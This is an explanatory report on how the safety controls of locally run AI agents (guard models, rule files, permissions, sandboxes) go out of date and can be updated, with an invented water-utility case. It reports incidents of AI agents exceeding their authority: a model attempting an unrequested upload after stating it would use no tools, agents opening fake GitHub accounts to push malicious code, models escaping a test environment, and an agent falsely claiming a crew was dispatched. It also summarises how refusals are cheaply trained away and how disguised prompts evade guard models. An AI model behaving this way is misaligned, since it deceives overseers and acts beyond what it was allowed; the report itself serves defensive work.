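# Updating the safety controls of locally deployed AI agents

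## What the safety controls of a local agent are, and who can change them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with tools, for example by reading files, running commands, sending messages or changing settings in other software. A locally deployed agent runs on hardware that its user or owner controls, such as a laptop, an office server or a computer in a pumping station. A safety control is any part of the agent or its surroundings that limits what the agent may do. Some controls are part of the model itself, which its developers have trained to refuse certain requests. Others, such as filters, rules, permissions and barriers, are outside the model. The controls need updating because people keep finding dangerous behaviors that nobody anticipated when setting them, but updates are difficult when the people making them don't own the machine.

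OpenClaw and Nanobot are typical programs of this kind. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes them as complete products that an ordinary user can install. They run with the full privileges of whoever launches them, which in practice means access to the command line, files, browser and stored passwords. Every component of the agent shares these privileges, so nothing in the agent's own design keeps a fault in one component from spreading.

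### Why people run agents on their own machines

*AI Goes Off the Grid*, a 2025 review, lists the usual reasons for running AI locally: lower cost, privacy, independence from a provider that might raise prices or withdraw the service, and the ability to work without a network. Privacy matters most to people with a duty of confidentiality. For example, a lawyer who pastes client papers into a cloud service risks losing legal privilege over them.

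Cost is currently the weakest of these reasons. The researcher Thomas Hegghammer spent £1,500 on two used graphics cards. In *Are local LLMs worth it?* (2026), he estimates that the best model they can run at a decent speed handles about 70 percent of the tasks he uses agents for, and he cannot always tell in advance which ones. Data centers rent out much larger open models at a tenth to a twentieth of the price of the commercial flagships. But renting is not an option for a site with no network or an owner whose data may not leave the building.

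Companies are building software for such owners. *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access* (Delgado, 2026) describes Arc, a desktop agent from the business-software company ServiceNow. Arc runs on OpenShell, NVIDIA software that confines an agent to a closed-off area of the computer under policies the user defines. For instance, a developer can let a coding agent edit one project freely but block its access to the rest of the computer.

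### The layers of control

A local agent typically has five layers of control, some much easier to change than others. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) compares several kinds of update by size and by whether a human can audit them. The table applies this comparison to an agent's controls. "Weights" are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves. An "adapter" is a small file of extra weights that modifies a model without replacing it.

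| Layer | Where it sits | Size of an update | Can a person read the change? | Who can alter it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | In the model's weights | Gigabytes for a new model, megabytes for an adapter | No | The model's developer, by releasing new weights; anyone who holds the file, by training it further |
| Guard model | In a second model file beside the agent | Up to gigabytes for new weights, kilobytes for a new written policy | Weights no, policy yes | The guard's developer; the operator, by swapping the file or editing the policy |
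| Rule set | In a text file | Kilobytes | Yes | Anyone with permission to write to the file |
| Tool permissions | In the accounts, keys and access lists of the tools | A few settings | Yes | Whoever administers the tool |
| Sandbox | In the operating system and the software around the agent | Kilobytes for settings, a software release for the program | Settings yes, program code only by specialists | An administrator of the machine; the sandbox's developer |

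Trained refusals are the hardest layer to inspect. No line in a weight file corresponds to "do not write malware", and comparing two versions number by number reveals nothing useful, so the only way to learn what an update did is to test the model. Removing refusals is easier. *AI Goes Off the Grid* cites one group that stripped nearly all of them from models of up to 70 billion parameters for under $200, and another that used 100 training examples and an hour on a consumer graphics card to make Llama 2 comply with almost every unsafe prompt it had refused. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that further training on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals. Operators who tune a model on their own maintenance records may therefore weaken this layer without noticing.

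A guard model is a separate, usually smaller model that judges the agent's inputs, actions or outputs. Many guards run in the cloud, which defeats the purpose of a private agent because a cloud guard for a phone agent has to receive every screen, including payments and medical records. In *MobileGrail*, Zhang, Li and Chen (2026) therefore trained a guard small enough to run on the device. In a test of 110 tasks, it cut fully successful attacks from 13 to 3, and the agent completed 58 tasks with the guard and 48 without it.

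Small guard models still miss a lot of harmful material. Microsoft's *AI Guardrails Implementation in a Disconnected Environment* describes how a guard was chosen for sites without internet access. The chosen model, Llama-Guard-3-1B, has about a billion parameters and typically answers in 0.02 seconds. It wrongly flagged 0.61 percent of harmless material and let through 19 percent of harmful material, compared with 38 percent let through by the eight-billion-parameter version.

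How an operator updates a guard depends on its design. If the guard learned its forbidden categories in training, adding a category may well require new weights. Some newer guards, including AdaGuard (0.6 to 8 billion parameters) and NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B*, read the policy as text each time they make a judgment. An operator can update such a guard by adding one sentence to the policy, but the guard may still apply that sentence incorrectly. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that its four-billion-parameter model was 89 percent accurate on one test set and 72 percent on another.

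The rule set is the machine-readable list of what the agent may do, may not do, or must ask about. NemoClaw, NVIDIA's kit for running OpenClaw and similar agents inside OpenShell, keeps it in a plain-text settings file. The file lists the folders the agent may read or change, the internet addresses it may contact, and which programs may contact those addresses with what kinds of request. A security team can compare the old and new versions line by line and approve the changes before they take effect, as NVIDIA's *How do I define an AI agent's security policy in a file* recommends.

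Tool permissions limit which requests a tool will accept. If the agent's database account is read-only, no instruction can make the agent write to the database. Products often don't clearly separate permissions from rules. In NemoClaw, the operator can switch a service between read-only and read-write access in the policy, and anything the policy doesn't list is blocked by default. When the agent tries to reach an unlisted address, OpenShell blocks the connection, logs it and asks the operator for approval, which lasts for that session, according to NVIDIA's *Network Policies*. *AgentWall* (2026) describes a similar system that checks the agent's intended actions before they reach the machine, and also covers files and shell commands.

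The sandbox is the closed-off area in which the agent runs. OpenShell relies partly on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to enforce the sandbox's boundaries. NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* distinguishes limits that an operator can change while the agent is running from those that the operator cannot. Changes to network rules take effect without a restart, although a raw data stream that is already open continues under the old rules. File and process limits are fixed when the sandbox starts, so changing them requires destroying the sandbox and creating a new one. This is a minor nuisance on a laptop, but at a plant that runs around the clock it may have to wait for a maintenance window.

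The agent itself can also change the controls. If it runs with its user's full privileges and the rule file is in a folder that user can edit, the agent can edit the file too. A sandbox prevents this only if the rules are stored outside the area where the agent is allowed to write.

### What a hosted provider can do that a local publisher cannot

A hosted model's weights, filters and rules sit on the provider's servers, where customers send their requests, so a fix there reaches everyone at once. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI releases in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, in April 2025, and restored the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Anyone can download the other model, gpt-oss-120b, and people were doing so more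 than three million times a month. OpenAI has no reliable way to withdraw those copies. It can publish a better version, but as Tse and colleagues note of open models generally, such a fix works only where people downstream choose to adopt it.

Under central control, the customer cannot decline a change or keep the old version if the new one breaks something. Some people run agents locally for this reason, and an update system that simply restored the provider's power would take away part of the benefit they wanted.

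This report distinguishes three roles. The publisher, called the "manufacturer" in medical-device rules and the "product supplier" in industrial standards, writes and signs an update. The operator, called the "asset owner" in industrial standards, is the person or organization that runs the agent and is responsible for it. The user gives the agent its tasks. On a private laptop, the operator and the user are the same person. If a company installs Arc on staff computers, the company is the operator and the employees are the users. There are at least two publishers in that case, because ServiceNow makes the agent and NVIDIA makes the sandbox. An operator that writes rules for its own agents is also the publisher of those rules.

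### How an update reaches the agent

Agents range from being online all day to never being online. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis propose five connectivity regimes, numbered C0 to C4. Their scheme is not an established standard, but it is useful because it shows which updates each kind of connection allows. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

| Regime | Connection | How updates arrive | Example |
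|---|---|---|---|
| C0, cloud-connected | Permanent broadband; the model runs wholly or partly in the cloud | Continuously, from the provider | An office agent that acts on the desktop but does its reasoning in a data center |
| C1, edge-assisted | The model runs locally, with the cloud as a fallback | Through frequent synchronization | A laptop agent that passes hard questions to a larger model elsewhere |
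| C2, offline-capable | Works offline and connects periodically | At scheduled times | An agent on a survey ship that synchronizes in port |
| C3, disconnected with controlled updates | No routine two-way connection | As signed files on approved media or over a one-way link | An agent in a factory whose control network only receives data |
| C4, air-gapped | No physical connection to outside networks | By hand, with checks before activation | An agent in a high-security facility |

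An agent in C0 and one in C1 may have the same broadband connection and differ only in where the model runs, so the steps are not strictly a scale of isolation. Arc, which can use small models and escalate to larger ones, would belong in C1 if the small model runs on the laptop and the large one in a data center.

The less network access an agent has, the less it can ask others whether an update is genuine, and the more it depends on checks it can do alone. Hashes and digital signatures make such checks possible. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file by a fixed method. Changing even one character of the file changes the fingerprint, and if the method is sound, nobody can in practice construct a different file with the same fingerprint. A digital signature is a value that a publisher computes from that fingerprint with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm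 that the holder of the secret key signed the file and that the file has not changed since. Neither tool shows whether a rule is wise, foolish or malicious, and an attacker may exploit that.

### Owners who do not want the controls

All of this assumes that the operator wants the controls to work, and nothing forces them to. Casper and colleagues write that anyone who has the model on their own machine can trivially switch off external filters and, given enough data, train away the refusals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes the same view of open models. An owner who can delete a guard model can also refuse its next version. A signature does not prevent this, because the owner also controls the software that checks it.

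How much this matters depends on how many owners would remove safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users lack the skill or incentive to do so, and the main concern is highly motivated malicious actors. Skill is less of a barrier than it seems, because an ordinary user can download a version that someone more expert has already stripped of its safeguards, as Tse and colleagues observe. The point about incentives is stronger. Hospitals, factories and careful private owners have good reason to keep an agent from doing damage. Their usual problem is that they have not heard of the danger or cannot install the fix in time. Updates mainly protect these willing operators, their users and the people who depend on them. They do little against someone who intends to misuse an agent.

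### An invented case: the water utility

The following case is invented, and later sections return to it. A water utility runs 400 maintenance agents, ten at each of 40 pumping stations. Each agent takes about 300 actions a day, such as reading sensors, ordering parts, adjusting pump schedules, and filing reports. The stations belong to regime C3, which means they have no routine two-way connection to the outside, and the utility may change software only during one maintenance window a month. The utility is the operator, its technicians are the users, and an outside company publishes the agent and its rules.

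Suppose the utility receives a report that agents of this type sometimes silence an alarm to finish a task. No current rule forbids it. The sandbox can't simply block the connection to the alarm system, because the agents need it to do their work. The guard model may not catch the problem either, because a muted pump alarm fits none of the 13 hazard categories in Microsoft's evaluation, which range from violent crimes to elections. If the alarm system accepts ordinary web requests, one line in a rule file like NemoClaw's could block the request that silences an alarm. If it uses another protocol, OpenShell would pass the traffic through without reading it, and the utility would have to change the agents' accounts in the alarm system so that they can't silence alarms. Either change is small, but it may also hinder a technician's agent that has good reason to mute an alarm during a repair.

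The utility now has to choose between two risks. Controls that are never updated become outdated, as these already have. The 400 agents together take 120,000 actions a day, so if a fix waits the full 30 days for the next window, they will take 3.6 million actions under the old rules, some of which may silence an alarm that matters. But if the utility lets the outside company change the rules immediately and remotely, that company, or anyone who steals its signing key, can alter what 400 agents do at 40 pumping stations.

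## Which controls can stay fixed and which must be updatable

The utility's dilemma is less severe if some of its controls never need changing. Here, a fixed control is one that nobody can change remotely. The operator can still replace it by hand after a new safety review, much as it would a pressure valve. Freezing an agent means making all of its controls fixed.

### How a fixed control goes out of date

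A control can stop working even if nobody changes it. Attackers may find a new method, or the model may do something nobody has seen it do before. The operator may replace the model, give the agent a new tool or assign it a different task. The law may also change.

New attacks are the best documented of these causes. Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company, sells a guard model that screens messages to and from its customers' AI systems. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts 15 kinds of threat that made retraining necessary between April and June 2026, after one version went into service on 30 March. Some were familiar requests in an unfamiliar form, such as classical Chinese. Others were plainly worded requests on subjects that the guard's training had left out. A bank might notice, for instance, that the guard was passing requests for help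 with gambling. A new law can create such a gap overnight, because text on a newly regulated subject looks the same as text the guard rightly passed the day before.

A new model can defeat a control that relied on the old model's habits. Suppose a filter searches the agent's written reasoning for plans to change a setting. If the new model changes settings without writing down a plan, the filter will miss the change. New tools cause a simpler problem because the old rules don't mention them. If the water utility lets its agents message contractors, rules about pumps won't cover what an agent may tell a contractor. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) notes that companies often change the instructions, tools and data sources of agents in commercial use, and that a guard's description of proper behavior has to change with them.

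A control that suits one task can obstruct another. After an AI-driven break-in at Hugging Face, a site where people share open models, the company's staff tried to analyze the attacker's commands with commercial models. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", according to Hugging Face, as quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog. The staff finished the job with GLM-5.2, an open model running on their own hardware, according to InfoQ (2026). The filters in this case were hosted, not local, but a local guard that checked only the text would fail in the same way, since a defender and an attacker may submit exactly the same commands.

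### New behavior from an unchanged model

The remaining cause, unexpected behavior from a model that nobody has altered, has a recent and disputed example. On 26 October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere reported on a sandbox test of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model that Alibaba had released in August. Cohere had given the model a security analyst's task, writing a rule that detects malicious downloads. According to *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026), the model instead listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer programs the machine had, read the network settings and tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba storage address in Beijing. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* reports that just before this, the model had stated in its reasoning that it would use no tools. The upload failed because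 the sandbox had no outside connection.

The model probably had no malicious purpose. *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the upload contained only a fixed test string and none of the information the model had just looked up. Cohere accepts that the model may have learned this behavior from training examples. Some critics suggested that the model was testing its detection rule, though the task concerned downloads, not uploads. The storage address didn't exist when Franzen's publication checked it afterward. Cohere also competes with Alibaba for customers and published no comparable results for other models, including its own. The incident therefore doesn't show that Alibaba collects data this way, or that Qwen is riskier than its rivals.

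It does show how easily a rare behavior can escape testing. Cohere saw it in fewer than one call in 100,000, and when it repeated the same prompt, the model wrote the rule. If the true rate were one in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing the behavior at least once. The water utility's agents take that many actions in two and a half days. If each action involved one call to such a model, the utility could expect about 36 similar incidents a month.

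Cohere also tried to provoke the behavior by giving the model the beginning of its own command and letting it continue. In 23 to 36 percent of the continuations, the model tried to contact the address from which cloud servers collect temporary access keys. Franzen notes that these percentages are weak evidence of how the model behaves in normal use, because Cohere had supplied the start of the command.

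The sandbox stopped the upload even though nobody had foreseen it. A rule naming the Beijing address could only have been written afterwards. Bartlett (2026), in *Your local model can't reach the internet. Its tools can*, argues that the cause doesn't matter to someone running a model at home. A model only turns text into more text, and it needs a tool to open a connection. Bartlett recommends blocking all outgoing traffic from the tools except to listed addresses, which works equally well whether the cause is a spy, a training accident or a clumsy experiment.

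### How guard models cope with newer attacks

Guard models have to recognize danger, so new attacks affect them more than they affect a control such as removing the network connection. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested LlamaGuard-8B, a widely used guard from Meta, on 100 harmful requests, and the guard blocked 72 percent. When the same requests were disguised using three methods absent from its training, it blocked 50, 20 and 12 percent, depending on the method. The sample is small and the paper was making the case for its own guard, but the underlying requests were the same each time, so the disguises account for the drop.

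*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 unpublished prompts written for the study. The best guard overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, judged 91 percent of the public prompts correctly but only 34 percent of the unpublished ones. With 145 unpublished prompts, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, far too small to explain the 57-point gap. Qwen3Guard-8B should have refused nearly all of the unpublished prompts, which presented harmful requests as, for example, ordinary business or research. These prompts were not necessarily written after the guards were built. Developers may have trained their guards on the public prompts, though Young could not prove this.

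The study also included Llama-Guard-3-1B, the guard that Microsoft chose for sites without internet access. Its accuracy fell only from 61 to 51 percent, but it started low. Across all of Young's prompts, it wrongly refused 36 percent of the harmless ones and missed 42 percent of the harmful ones, whereas Microsoft measured 0.61 percent and 19 percent. Different test material probably explains much of the gap. Microsoft relied mainly on 416 requests in eight areas, such as fraud, drugs and cybercrime, and left tests of prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads) for a later phase.

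Microsoft had few alternatives, because its own cloud filter needs the internet and a specially trained version of its small Phi model needed too much computing power for an offline site. The design document lists easy integration of new models as a goal but gives no procedure for getting a new guard to a disconnected site. An operator that copies the design will have to write its own, because the published error rates cover only the kinds of request that Microsoft tested.

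Measuring how a guard's performance changes over time requires dated attacks, but most collections don't include dates. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) therefore assembled 3,900 attacks and 19,650 harmless requests, all dated between February and December 2023. Harmless requests need dates too, because what ordinary users ask for also changes.

The Sangfor study comes closest to a direct measurement. Ming and colleagues tested the guard as it stood on 30 March on six threats that appeared in customers' traffic over the next three months, then retrained it for each threat in turn. The table gives F1 scores, which range from 0 to 100 and fall when a guard misses harmful messages or blocks harmless ones.

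| Threat | Guard of 30 March | First version retrained for the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 73 | 97 |
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 22 | 99 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61 | 99 |
| Help with gambling | 52 | 99 |
| Requests framed as role-play | 84 | 98 |
| Requests disguised in mathematical symbols | 58 | 97 |

The first column overstates how fast a typical guard ages. The researchers, some of whom work for Sangfor, selected threats that had already got past the company's guard, so low scores were to be expected. Yet guards from other developers had similar gaps. On misinformation about territorial sovereignty, none of eight open guards scored above 27. Sangfor's March guard was still good at what its training had covered. On six older, general tests, it did almost as well as its June successor, with differences of about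 three points at most.

An outdated guard can block too much as well as too little. The March guard caught only 43 percent of the harmful gambling requests. On role-play requests, it caught 97 percent of the harmful ones but also blocked 67 percent of the harmless ones. In a pumping station, such a guard could delay repairs because technicians have started phrasing their instructions differently.

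Updates narrow these gaps but don't close them. *DARWIN* (2026) describes a simulation in which an automated attacker and a guard repeatedly adapt to each other. A later version of the attacker got past an early guard 84 percent of the time. When the kinds of attack were new to the guard, updating it cut their success rate from 54 to 26 percent, while the rate for a baseline trained without evolving attacks was 49 percent. Since some unfamiliar attacks still get past an updated guard, an operator needs other limits as well.

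### Forbidden lists and permitted lists

Written rules come in two basic forms. A forbidden list blocks the actions on it and allows all others, while a permitted list allows only the actions on it.

Forbidden lists are usually based on past failures. *AgentGuard* (2026) shows how developers can build them systematically for coding agents. It starts with 642 recorded failures, such as agents carrying out unsafe requests or inventing results when a file was missing. It uses 461 of these records to write rules and keeps 100 other tasks aside to test whether the rules also work on unfamiliar jobs. Rules made this way may well prevent similar failures, but they are less likely to help with kinds of failure that aren't in the records. *Persona Guardrail* likewise finds that fixed rules give predictable results but often miss new attacks.

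Agents can be inventive in ways that are hard to list in advance. According to a passage Willison quotes, the UK AI Security Institute ran 122 attempts at two cybersecurity exercises and found 19 cases in which agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's model Mythos 5 opened an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and asked a project's maintainer to accept malicious code. It then opened a second account and posed as another person to support its own request. Few rule writers would have thought to forbid this. A list of permitted websites would have prevented it only if the list excluded GitHub, which many coding agents need for their work.

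The water utility faces the same problem with its alarms. In the table below, the forbidden list dates from before the report. The narrow permitted list lets agents read alarms and sensors and change pump speeds within set limits. The broad one lets them use the alarm system and pump controls in any way.

| What the agent tries to do | Forbidden list | Narrow permitted list | Broad permitted list |
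|---|---|---|---|
| Silence an alarm to finish a task | Allows it | Refuses it | Allows it |
| Silence an alarm during a repair, at a technician's request | Allows it | Refuses it | Allows it |
| Raise the pressure at which an alarm sounds | Allows it | Refuses it | Allows it |
| Read a type of sensor that the utility installed last week | Allows it | Allows it | Refuses it |
| Start a backup pump in a storm | Allows it | Refuses it, unless this counts as a change of speed | Allows it |

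The forbidden list fails because nobody anticipated that an agent might silence alarms. The narrow permitted list blocks this anyway, but the broad one doesn't, so a permitted list's protection depends on its wording. An agent could use a permission intended for routine adjustments to raise an alarm's threshold, which has much the same effect as silencing it.

A narrow list will block some legitimate work. Suppose, for illustration, that it covers 99 percent of that work. If nearly all of the agents' 120,000 daily actions are legitimate, the list will wrongly refuse about 1,200 of them, or 30 at each station. If a technician needs one minute to check and approve each, that takes 20 hours of staff time a day. At 99.9 percent coverage, it takes two hours. Technicians who face 30 requests a day may also start approving them unread, and the list would then protect very little. Some refusals are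 also dangerous in themselves, as with the backup pump.

Permitted lists also go out of date, but a local operator can update them more easily. They have to change when the operator's own work changes, which the operator knows best, whereas updating a forbidden list requires news of dangers that usually comes from outside. The utility can add a new sensor to its permitted list without waiting for a publisher. Until it does, the agent can't read the sensor, a nuisance the technicians will notice quickly. They might not notice a missing entry on a forbidden list until an alarm fails to sound.

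### The case for freezing everything

An operator might still prefer to freeze all of its controls. The operator has tested the agent with these controls, and any update could break behavior that the tests confirmed. A system that accepts no updates also gives attackers no update channel to hijack, and it keeps outside companies from gaining power over the pumps.

Sangfor's results give some support to the worry that retraining can spoil existing behavior. When the company retrained its guard to deal with gambling, the score on one older general test fell by four points, then recovered most of the loss in the next round. Sangfor's release rule allows a drop of up to five points on an earlier threat, which might be the threat that matters most to a hospital or a water utility.

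But a frozen system is less well tested than it appears. Most test programs would have missed Qwen's rare upload attempt, and Young's results show that a guard can do well on familiar prompts and badly on others. An unchanged guard's accuracy can also vary with its instructions. Young gave five guards the same test prompts under seven different sets of instructions, and the accuracy of one, Google's ShieldGemma-2B, ranged from 49 to 69 percent. An operator that freezes a guard but updates the software that feeds it may therefore change how the guard behaves.

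Freezing the controls removes the update channel, which is a considerable benefit for a site with dangerous machinery, but it also makes existing mistakes permanent. Bartlett tried two settings of a common Linux tool that should have cut a test agent off from the internet. Both let it through, and only one left any trace in the logs. Unknown flaws are harder still to rule out. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* describes two models that escaped a test environment through a previously unknown flaw in its software. The decision to keep an agent off the internet can stand for years, but the software that enforces it will need repairs.

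The objection to outside power is a good reason to refuse updates that a publisher imposes, but not changes that the operator writes or approves. Freezing everything makes most sense for an agent whose model, tools, surrounding software and task will also stay the same, and which reads nothing written by strangers. The utility's agents order parts, so they probably read suppliers' messages, and a frozen guard would face new attacks without any new training.

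### How to sort the controls

The operator can start with the damage that an agent's tools could do. For each serious physical or financial effect, the operator looks for a limit to place beyond the agent's reach, such as in a pump's own controller or in the purchasing system. These limits can stay fixed. Most of the remaining controls, including filters, detection rules and guard models, work by recognizing something suspicious, and they need a way to receive updates.

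In most doubtful cases, a control can stay fixed if it would still work against a method nobody has thought of yet, and must be updatable if it would not. A pressure limit in the pump controller would still work, because the controller rejects an excessive setting whether an attacker, a faulty model or a mistaken technician sent it. A guard model might not, because it depends on the new method resembling what it was trained on. The water utility's controls might be divided as follows.

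| Control | Would it work against an unknown method? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum pressure in the pump's controller | Yes | Fixed |
| Monthly spending cap in the purchasing system | Yes, though an agent could still waste money up to the cap | Fixed |
| No route from the agents to the internet | Yes, unless the software enforcing it has a flaw | Fixed limit, with repairs to the software |
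| Permitted list | Mostly, if the permissions are narrow | The utility changes it as the work changes |
| Forbidden list | No | Updatable |
| Guard model and its written policy | Not reliably | Updatable |

Whether the alarm rule can stay fixed depends on how the utility words it. "Do not silence an alarm merely to finish a task" requires a guard model to judge the agent's reasons, and that model must be updatable. The utility could instead allow only technicians to silence high-priority alarms or change their thresholds. That limit holds whatever the agent's reasons and whatever trick it tries, so it can stay fixed once it is in place. For minor alarms, the agents could ask for approval.

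The utility still has to make this change once, on 400 agents that are already in use. A fixed limit can block unforeseen methods of causing an effect, but only if someone has thought to prohibit that effect. Nobody had thought of a silenced alarm until the report arrived. An operator that fixes its hard limits therefore still needs a safe way to add a new one.

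## Letting the controls learn on the device

If the controls learn from what happens on site, an operator can add new limits without involving an outsider. For example, when a technician reports that an agent wrongly silenced an alarm, software on the operator's own machines turns the report into a rule, which the guard model then applies. Like freezing, this needs no outside update channel. But no publisher tests the changes, and the controls learn only from incidents that someone at the site has noticed.

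### How LiSA turns reports into rules

*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improves a guard without retraining it. The guard allows or refuses each proposed action, and users report some of its mistakes along with the right answer. LiSA works in four steps, the first three of which run at the end of each day.

1. A larger language model reads the day's reports and writes up to three general rules, each recommending that the guard allow or refuse some kind of action.
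2. LiSA merges rules that mean nearly the same thing, keeps the most typical wording and adds up the reports for and against.
3. It looks for groups of similar cases in which users wanted some allowed and others refused, and fills in a template with narrow rules that state the difference. In one example, people could mention that a friend had attended a public lecture, but not that he had attended a fringe group's event.
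4. When the guard next judges an action, LiSA adds the closest rules to its instructions, at most two general and two narrow ones. If no rule qualifies, the guard decides as it did before.

This works only with a guard that can follow written rules, so Llama-Guard-3-1B might not benefit. Kim and colleagues used two general-purpose models, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Claude Haiku 4.5.

LiSA holds back a general rule until enough reports support it. It counts the supporting reports, *s*, and the contradicting ones, *c*, and initially treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely for the rule's true accuracy. Given the counts, the accuracy has a Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *c*) distribution. LiSA uses the rule only if there is at least a 95 percent chance that its accuracy exceeds 0.55. For a rule without contradictions, the accuracy exceeded with 95 percent probability is 0.05 raised to the power 1/(*s*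 + 1). This is 0.549 with four supporting reports, just below the threshold, and 0.607 with five. With one contradicting report, the rule needs about seven supporting reports.

The requirement is looser than it sounds, because a new rule starts with one point of support for every report that day with the same verdict, regardless of subject. If technicians file five complaints in one day on five subjects, each time reporting that the guard should have refused, a rule drawn from just one of them takes effect immediately. The narrow rules are exempt from the requirement.

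Kim and colleagues tested LiSA in simulation on two collections of privacy cases and one of harmful agent tasks. The guard judged 50 or 60 cases a day for five to ten days and received a correction for every mistake. They compared LiSA with a guard that didn't change and three earlier methods: AGrail, which keeps a checklist; Synapse, which stores the corrected cases themselves; and ReasoningBank, which writes general rules but doesn't hold any back. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over the two verdicts, on cases set aside for testing.

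| Method | All reports correct | 10 percent wrong | 20 percent wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 82 | 82 | 82 |
| AGrail | 86 | 85 | 83 |
| Synapse | 89 | 88 | 86 |
| ReasoningBank | 94 | 88 | 86 |
| LiSA | 96 | 93 | 92 |

When reports are correct, most of LiSA's lead over ReasoningBank comes from the narrow rules, and LiSA scores 93 without them. Holding rules back matters more when reports are unreliable. With 20 percent of reports wrong, LiSA scores 85 if it uses every rule without holding any back, and 88 if it evaluates rules by their simple success rate, which is perfect for a rule that has been used once and was right.

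A real site would probably do worse, since users don't report every mistake. It may also lack a good model to write the rules. All the models in the study ran in Google's cloud. When the small Gemini model wrote the rules instead of the large one, the score fell from 96.2 to 91.5. That is still well above the 81.8 of a guard that learns nothing, so a disconnected site with a modest model could well benefit.

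### SafeCoEvo and the files it may change

*SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent's own instructions change as well. After each task, a second model, the evolution agent, reads the full record and a verdict on whether the agent acted safely and finished the job. It may then edit five kinds of file.

| File | Contents | Evidence needed for a change |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Short lessons | A confirmed failure with a lesson that applies to other tasks |
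| Permissions | Lessons about what the user has authorized | A confirmed failure involving authorization |
| Skills | Step-by-step procedures | A gap in an existing procedure; for a new one, the same failure in at least three tasks |
| Instructions | General guidance for the agent | A broad problem that no narrower file can fix |
| Guard policy | How the agent should interpret the guard's verdicts | Repeated misreadings; one wrong verdict is not enough |

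The evolution agent must not change the agent's model, program code or tools, or the evaluator that supplies the verdicts. It also must not add new kinds of files or write lessons that teach the agent to get around a safety control. It should make no changes when the evidence is weak.

In a task much like the water utility's work, a user asked an agent to deal with power outages in the "northern sector" of a city. The agent noted that it couldn't tell which grid this meant, but picked one and restored power there. It then reported that a maintenance team was on its way, although the system's status showed that nobody had been sent. The evolution agent wrote two lessons from this task: not to change critical infrastructure while the target is unclear, and not to claim something that the latest check contradicts.

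SafeCoEvo also retrains its guard, but less often: only once in the main test, after 512 of 1,024 tasks. The training penalizes missed dangers more heavily than false alarms. Cheng and colleagues used 200 separate tasks to choose the best version.

Without protection, the agent caused an unsafe outcome in 75 percent of the 1,024 tasks and completed 23 percent. With SafeCoEvo's controls frozen, it caused unsafe outcomes in 28 percent and completed 44 percent. When the safety files were allowed to change, unsafe outcomes fell to 18 percent and completion rose to 75 percent. Retraining the guard as well brought unsafe outcomes down to 14 percent and completion up to 76 percent. With SHE, an earlier system that also revises its own safety files, the agent caused unsafe outcomes in 24 percent of tasks and completed 64 percent.

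The gains didn't carry over equally to new tasks. Learning cut unsafe outcomes from 20 percent to none on 200 tasks involving attacks, but unsafe outcomes rose from 17 to 23 percent on 100 tasks that tested safety more generally. That rise is only six tasks and could be chance, and a version whose guard had trained on all 1,024 tasks matched the original 17 percent, but there is no sign that learning helped on the general tasks. The utility's silenced alarms are more like these tasks because they involve no attacker. SafeCoEvo also received a reliable verdict after every task, and a pumping station doesn't get one.

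### Do updates make a personal agent less safe?

In *Safe Personal RSI*, Pei, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested this on software for Kicker, a personal health assistant. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, which here means only changes to the assistant's written instructions. They wrote two deliberately risky edits. One encouraged the assistant to accept reasonable offers and report completion briefly. The other told it to empty the inbox, share mailbox details on request and stop asking questions. They then put each version through 140 runs, each with an email designed to make it disclose information, agree to something or otherwise exceed its authority.

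| Model | Violations with original instructions | With the first edit | With the second edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Qwen3-14B | 21 | 39 | 55 |

The same edit can therefore be nearly harmless with one model and dangerous with another. Qwen3-14B is the smallest of the three and the most likely to run on an owner's hardware. The results don't show how often ordinary updates do harm, because Pei and colleagues chose these edits to cause problems.

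Their admission test determines whether an edit replaces the current instructions. It first searches for cases in which the new version fails and repeats them to confirm the failures. It then undoes parts of the edit to find the cause and attempts up to two repairs. The resulting version must complete at least five runs. No category of violation may appear in more than 10 percent of them, and the worst category may be no more frequent than the worst one under the current instructions. The new version must also be at least as useful as the current one, with a narrow exception for cheaper versions. A confirmed failure in a case about unauthorized disclosure blocks the edit even after a repair. If no version passes, the current instructions stay in place.

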